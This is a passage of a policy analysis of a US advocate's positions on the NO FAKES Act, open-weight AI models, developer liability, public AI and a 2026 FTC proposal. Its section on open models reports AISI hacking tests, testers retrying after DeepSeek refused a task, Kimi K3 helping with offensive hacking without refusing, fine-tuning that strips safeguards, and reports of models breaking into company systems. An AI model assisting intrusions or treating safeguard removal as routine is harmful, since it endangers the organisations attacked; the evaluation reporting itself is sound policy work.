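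Public Knowledge supports notice and takedown for intimate images, where the risk to legitimate speech is smaller. But it criticised the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them, because the law has no penalty for false complaints and no duty to restore material. It fully supports the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of AI-made intimate images sue. On commercial harm, it advises Congress, "Do not create new intellectual property rights".

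### How the NO FAKES bill works

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would create a right over digital replicas. The current text, in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), dates from 24 June 2026. Part III of the series and the Hogg and Garcia article address the previous version, so some of their objections no longer apply.

Each person would hold a property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. They could not sell it outright while alive, but could license it for up to 10 years, exclusively if they wished. The licence would need a signature and a "reasonably specific" description of the intended uses. A minor's licence would need court approval, last no more than five years and end at 18. These rules would not apply to union contracts that deal with replicas.

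Public Knowledge fears that websites will slip licences into their terms of service, and that unions may trade away the interests of lesser-known members to get better terms for stars. It also regrets that the drafters dropped language meant to ensure that people had a lawyer. The signature rule may not help much, since US law often treats a click as a signature. Another clause weakens the 10-year limit by letting a company keep using a replica in a finished recording or film after the licence expires, if the use fits the licence's terms. This makes more sense for a film than for an advertisement.

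After death, the right would pass to heirs or whoever else acquired it. They would hold it for 10 years and could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years, if they showed recent public use. In a Public Knowledge statement, Rose attacked the 70-year term in an earlier draft. The June text makes renewal easy for musicians' estates because keeping an old recording on sale counts as use.

The takedown rules would require a platform to remove material as soon as feasible after a valid notice. Sites built on user uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the material's digital fingerprint. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Hogg and Garcia compare these rules to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Universal Music used against a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. They expect worse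 abuse under NO FAKES, which would not require the complainant to own a copyright.

Authors Alliance complained in *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) that creators could challenge a removal only by going to court. The 2026 text partly addresses this: uploaders could send a counter-notice, and anyone who knowingly sent a false notice would owe at least $25,000. But the uploader would have to sign in front of a notary, while the complainant could sign electronically. The platform could then refuse to restore the material. If it agreed, it would have to wait at least 14 days, so a campaign video removed two weeks before an election would come back too late.

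The bill exempts news reports, many documentary uses, and commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody "consistent with the public interest". The exemptions do not cover sexually explicit replicas. This partly addresses Public Knowledge's complaint that the previous version ignored intimate images, although the bill would still give victims no faster procedure than a celebrity whose replica is used in an unauthorised endorsement.

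In *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) objects that the list of exceptions is closed and that the First Amendment has no public-interest test. He cites Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor, who argued in committee that the country needed the bill because of an AI-made advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, which Welch said "was not satire". Balint is a sponsor of the House version, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. If a co-sponsor reads the exceptions this narrowly, platforms have good reason to remove political material when in doubt.

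The bill targets tools whose main purpose, or only significant commercial purpose, is to imitate specifically identified people without permission, and tools that sellers promote for that purpose. General-purpose image generators would have a safe harbour. Inserra therefore overstates the bill's reach when he writes that it would outlaw any tool capable of making a replica.

### The case for the bill

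In a 2023 comment, Garcia and Rose told the Copyright Office that state publicity laws vary and generally protect only people whose likeness has commercial value. These gaps are one of the best arguments for a new federal right. NO FAKES would cover everyone. A successful plaintiff could recover at least $5,000 per work from an individual, plus legal fees, so a victim who had lost no income could still afford to sue. Part II of Public Knowledge's series recommends this kind of fee rule.

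In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn's office gives the example of a Baltimore school principal targeted with a fake recording of him making racist remarks. He was not a celebrity, and his likeness had no commercial value.

Performers have more to gain from the licensing rules. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, supports the bill, as do the Authors Guild, Disney, Universal Music, Warner Music and OpenAI, according to IPWatchdog. Public Knowledge treats the corporate endorsements as a sign of who would benefit. It opposes Disney and OpenAI on this issue although both are among its donors. The bill would not give performers a single national rule, however, because it preserves any state-law claim over digital replicas that was available on 2 January 2025. This makes the law less simple than promised, but it also addresses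 Public Knowledge's fear that people would lose stronger protection under state law.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* notes that three Republicans, including Ted Cruz, nevertheless raised free speech concerns. Public Knowledge joined EFF and other civil liberties groups that month in a letter opposing the bill. On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, but Cruz objected, and one objection is enough to block it. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether the bill might cover satire from *The Onion* or the AI images that President Trump shares. Senator Chris Coons, the bill's lead sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". It had not become law by early December,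 and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Whether Garcia changed his mind

In 2023 Garcia and Rose wrote that they "broadly support" an individual right against AI replication, and that a federal right-of-publicity law "could be a strong tool" against deepfakes. In 2026 Hogg and Garcia criticized the NO FAKES Act for creating a new property right and a trade in "our faces, voices, and identities".

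These positions are closer than they look, because someone can consistently want a right to stop imitations and oppose a market in them. In the 2023 comment, Garcia and Rose warned that everything would depend on the details, including whether people could transfer the right, how long it would last and what platforms would be liable for. The main objections now are about those same details. Garcia and Rose also worried about a generated face that happened to match a stranger's, and the June 2026 text protects the maker in most such cases. Garcia's article with Hogg still asks for targeted laws against deepfake abuse.

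Garcia's position has nevertheless hardened. The 2023 comment left the form of the right open, while Public Knowledge's later series rules out new intellectual property rights altogether. Hogg and Garcia also say that long-standing common law already covers privacy and impersonation, whereas the 2023 comment stressed how few people publicity law protects. Privacy and publicity are different legal claims, so this is a change of emphasis rather than a flat contradiction.

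The bills Public Knowledge prefers would not cover the Baltimore principal's case. DEFIANCE covers intimate images and PADRA covers commercial harm, and his case involved neither. He would have to rely on state law, probably by suing for defamation, and pay for a lawyer himself.

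## Open-weight models, regulation and market concentration

Garcia objects to licensing partly because it raises the cost of entering the AI market. Open-weight models lower that cost, since a start-up can download a finished model and skip the most expensive stage of building one. He argued for protecting open-weight models in the March 2024 comment to NTIA with Bergmayer and Phillips, which also contains most of his ideas for regulating AI.

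### Openness as a spectrum

Garcia and colleagues reject a simple division between open and closed systems. A developer can publish some parts of an AI system and hold back others, and publishing only the weights comes fairly low on their scale. That is why they compare it to freeware, which comes without its source code. Fuller openness would add:

- a description of the model's architecture, detailed enough for others to reproduce it
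- a model card, which summarises how the developer trained the model and how much computing power that took
- the code for preparing data, training and testing, ideally under an open-source licence
- the code that runs the finished model
- the training and testing data, or at least detailed information about them

They call the data perhaps the most important item, because outsiders need it to check a developer's claims and trace biases. They want policy to reward every step towards openness. In 2025 Garcia suggested tax breaks, grants and public recognition.

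The freeware comparison understates what people can do with weights. Changing a program without its source code is hard, but users can fine-tune a model by training it a little further on new examples. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) notes that this takes much less skill and money than training from scratch. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a neglected language or remove its safeguards.

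### The case for open models

Garcia and colleagues want regulators to judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology. For example, somebody could modify an open model to produce disinformation, but people can already do that with Photoshop or a closed model.

Garcia and colleagues also doubt that the government can pick out the dangerous models in advance. NTIA was asking about "dual-use foundation models", a category for large models that could do serious harm. They reply that a general-purpose model has dangerous uses for the same reason it has good ones. Small models also keep catching up with large ones, so a rule based on size might soon fail to cover the models it was meant for.

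Garcia and colleagues weighed several benefits against the risk. Few companies can afford the computing power to train a leading model, but a start-up can build on open weights instead. Open models are cheaper to adapt for communities and niche markets that large companies overlook. Outsiders can also test them for bias or security flaws without the developer's permission. No binding rules required testing of closed models in 2024, so they saw openness as the only publicly accountable form of transparency available.

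Their argument about outside scrutiny borrows from open-source software, where volunteers find bugs by reading the code. Nobody can read billions of weights like that, and a developer who releases only weights is holding back much of what a reviewer would want. But researchers can run experiments on weights that a chat window doesn't allow. The UK government's AI Security Institute needs weights for some of its own safety research, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

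On competition, Garcia and colleagues rely on the example of the 1956 consent decree that settled a seven-year antitrust case against the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. Bell had to license its patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The decree opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents, and mostly small and young companies built on them.

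Open weights resemble Bell's patents in that newcomers get the results of expensive research free, but the parallel is otherwise loose. The decree required Bell to license its patents, whereas a company that publishes weights does so by choice and can keep its next model closed. Bell also had to stay out of most of its licensees' industries, but nothing similar stops an AI company from competing with start-ups that use its models. In a footnote, Garcia and colleagues cite research finding that compulsory licensing doesn't work where a dominant firm has other ways to shut out rivals. Large AI companies have such ways, including their computing power and large stores of user data. The Bell case is therefore better evidence for combining open weights with other remedies than for relying on them alone.

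Open models had nevertheless begun to put pressure on prices by August 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. This is real competition, but the models come from Chinese AI labs rather than the small American entrants that Garcia and colleagues had in mind.

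### The case for restricting some releases

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it permanently loses those powers over every copy that people run themselves. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Before release, a developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo this with further training.

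The best evidence on what this means in practice comes from hacking tests that AISI reported in July 2026. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models 70 short cybersecurity tasks and several simulated networks to attack. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The stronger model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. Open models had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how GLM-5.2 would do against a well-protected company.

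Other measurements give similar figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking. In October the research group Epoch AI put the best open model 6–7 months behind on hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability to calculate that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

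Safeguards did little to stop this. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers tried again a few times. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These tests all measure ability, and there is less evidence of actual misuse. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) based its warning about GLM-5.2 on benchmark results and on how easily users could remove the model's safety controls. Closed models have also broken into other companies' systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted in 2026, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

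A marginal-risk test can take account of all this, but the result depends on the baseline. The best closed model may be better at hacking than any open one, but a weaker open model still adds risk if the closed model's developer catches and bans attackers and the open model has no such controls. The added risk is smaller if defenders use the months before open models catch up to fix the flaws that closed models can already find, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Garcia's argument is still strong for disinformation, where capable tools have existed for years, but it has weakened for hacking since 2024 because open models now have dangerous skills and defenders have less time to prepare.

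No country can solve the problem by restricting only its own developers. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban would leave the rest of the world using Chinese models. He wants the US to develop open models with guardrails that users can't easily remove. Such guardrails are still a research goal, since AISI says no current approach guarantees safety.

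### NTIA's conclusion and current US policy

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. It adopted the marginal-risk framework and recommended no immediate restrictions. But it found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they "will never be appropriate in the future". It told the government to collect evidence, including on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and to be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. It also warned that proof of a model's danger might come only after its release.

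In a Public Knowledge statement, Garcia called the report "an important policy landmark". He said NTIA had correctly concluded that many of the supposed justifications for restrictions "are not supported by concrete evidence". This is fair, but it covers only the half of NTIA's finding that supported his position. He did welcome the plan to monitor risks and respond flexibly, which Public Knowledge had asked for.

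Federal policy has since become friendlier to American open models. An executive order of June 2026 set up government testing of powerful models before release. In August, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be tested, and that submission was voluntary. Xinhua added that open models could face review later if they make a breakthrough in capability. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, so its exact scope was unclear.

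The exemption is consistent with Garcia's view that closed systems should carry heavier duties. But it does not follow from his marginal-risk test, under which officials would have to examine an open model before deciding that it added little risk.

The government also promotes open models through the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. But the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

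### The regulation Garcia supports

Garcia and colleagues say that rules should be clear, because small companies, unlike large ones, can't afford to deal with legal uncertainty. The rules should also be flexible enough to keep working as the technology changes. The burden should depend on whether a project is commercial, how much computing power the developer has, and how large the company deploying the model is, so a hobbyist would have fewer duties than Google.

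They would divide enforcement between existing regulators, each dealing with foreseeable harms in its own sector, and a new expert agency that oversees AI as a whole. Responsibility would fall on whoever can best prevent a particular harm. A developer is often best placed to find bias built into a model, while a company that deploys the model commercially should check that it is safe and lawful for that use. Where neither could prevent misuse without severely limiting a general-purpose tool, the person who misused it should be legally responsible.

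Developers who keep their systems closed would face more oversight, on the grounds that outsiders can't inspect them. These principles can conflict. Amazon would face heavy duties because of its size, but light ones because Ergo's weights are open. A small lab could also release a dangerous model, and the lab's size wouldn't reduce the harm. Garcia and colleagues say duties should reflect a product's risks as well as its maker's resources and openness, but they don't say which should prevail.

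### How the liability proposal would work

American courts generally let software companies use their licence terms to disclaim responsibility for defects. Makers of physical products such as power tools usually can't do this, and they may face strict liability, under which an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Garcia and colleagues want to hold AI developers to a higher standard than other software companies. Under their proposal, developers of open models could get more lenient treatment by having their models tested and certified before release.

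Suppose a start-up releases an open-weight model that recommends drug doses. A clinic uses it, the model treats a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, and the child receives more than twice the right dose. The family's losses come to $400,000.

If the start-up had certified the model, the law would treat the start-up as having met its duty of care. The start-up would get roughly the same protection as for ordinary software, so the disclaimer in its licence would probably hold. The family could still sue the clinic for failing to check the model, but if the clinic had checked it properly, the family might recover nothing.

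If the start-up had skipped certification, it would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm. The family wouldn't need to prove carelessness, only that the model's error caused the injury and that such an error was foreseeable, which is easy with a mix-up of units. The start-up would then owe the $400,000.

The proposal is harder to apply when someone alters the model. If a criminal removes the safeguards from an uncertified model and uses it to hack a hospital, a court could well call the harm foreseeable and make the developer pay damages, because AISI and CAISI have both warned that users can get round safeguards on open weights. This would conflict with Garcia and colleagues' advice to pursue the misuser when a developer can't prevent misuse. It would also make certification close to compulsory, although they present it as a choice. By contrast, a certified developer might keep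 its protection even though the altered version that did the damage had not passed the test.

### Whether certification would favour large firms

Testing has a large fixed cost, which a big company can more easily afford. If it cost $1 million per release, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.01% of that revenue, while a start-up with $3 million in the bank would lose a third of its money. Garcia and colleagues also expect certificates to need periodic renewal. They base the scheme on car safety and drug approval, and both the car and drug industries are expensive to enter. The alternative to certification is strict liability, under which a single judgment could bankrupt a small developer, while a large one could afford insurance.

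The proposal has two advantages for small developers. A certificate would give them legal certainty, which they need more than a company with a large legal department does. And because Garcia and colleagues offer the safe harbour only to open models, it would help a small open developer against a large closed one. But a large company that releases open weights could also use the safe harbour, and would find it cheaper than a small developer would.

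Certification would probably favour large firms unless the government paid for the testing or scaled the requirements. Scaling would fit Garcia and colleagues' general principles, but they don't apply it to certification. In a 2025 comment to the Trump administration, Garcia insisted that certifications and audits be more than "trust seals", which is sensible but implies more rigorous and expensive testing. For transparency, however, the comment relies mainly on voluntary standards, and it leaves out both the liability scheme and the new agency.

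### Public AI

Garcia also wants the government to counter concentration by supplying some of what start-ups lack. In the 2025 comment on the AI Action Plan, he compares Public AI to rural electrification and the interstate highways, which all private businesses could build on. He uses broadband as a warning. The government funded the early internet, private companies took over much of the physical network, and in his account Americans ended up with slow, expensive service and little competition.

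He proposes public investment in three areas:

- **Computing power.** The government would build research centres in agencies, universities and national laboratories instead of subsidising private data centres. Schools and libraries could host smaller facilities. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, is his starting point, but he wants to include small businesses and individuals.
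- **Data.** Public repositories would offer well-prepared datasets for research and commerce, with the Library of Congress helping to curate them.
- **Models.** Federal agencies, laboratories and universities would build their own models and could publish them. This would save agencies from depending on one supplier and provide systems for public needs that don't make a profit.

Garcia gives no budget, which makes the programme hard to judge. Hedlin thinks the government would need to spend tens of billions of dollars to get competitive American open models. He would pay private labs on delivery instead of building models in public institutions. Paying on delivery spares taxpayers the cost of failures, but it leaves ownership with private companies, which Garcia wants to avoid.

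A smaller programme could still do a lot with existing models. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, a university could afford to test open models extensively, even if it could never train a frontier model. Testing is a more realistic use of public computing power than competing with the largest companies, and it would provide some of the outside scrutiny that Garcia expects from openness.

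### The 2026 FTC comment

Publicly owned models raise the question of how much the government should control their output. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat developers as deceiving consumers if they steered a model towards undisclosed ideological goals at the expense of accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF asked the agency to withdraw the proposal.

The three groups argue that accuracy makes sense for a tool that diagnoses disease, where doctors can establish the right answer, but not for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. Developers must make choices when they train a chatbot to be useful, so no neutral version exists for the FTC to restore. The groups regard those choices as protected speech and compare the proposal to a federal accuracy standard for newspapers. They also deny that the FTC can use a policy statement to override state AI laws, such as Colorado's rules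 on automated decisions about jobs and housing.

They say the FTC should continue to pursue false claims about products, as it did with a company that said its chatbot could replace a lawyer. They also see concentration in the AI industry as a concern that warrants competition enforcement. They support factual disclosure, perhaps including system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. They would wait before requiring companies to disclose benchmark scores, because many current benchmarks don't reliably measure what they are supposed to.

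This position is in tension with Public AI. The three groups accept that the government may be entitled to set ideological terms for the models it buys, as a 2025 executive order against "woke AI" does. An administration could presumably set such terms for the models it builds, too. Garcia wants Public AI to be publicly accountable, but he doesn't explain how a federal laboratory would resist a president who disliked its model's answers.

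Garcia's 2026 filing also conflicts in part with the liability proposal. In 2024 he and his colleagues wanted to treat AI models more like physical products, but in 2026 the three groups wrote that selling an AI system as a product "changes nothing" about its protection as speech. The two positions are compatible when a self-driving car hits someone, but they conflict when a chatbot gives bad medical advice. A developer facing strict liability for that advice could quote the 2026 filing in its defence.
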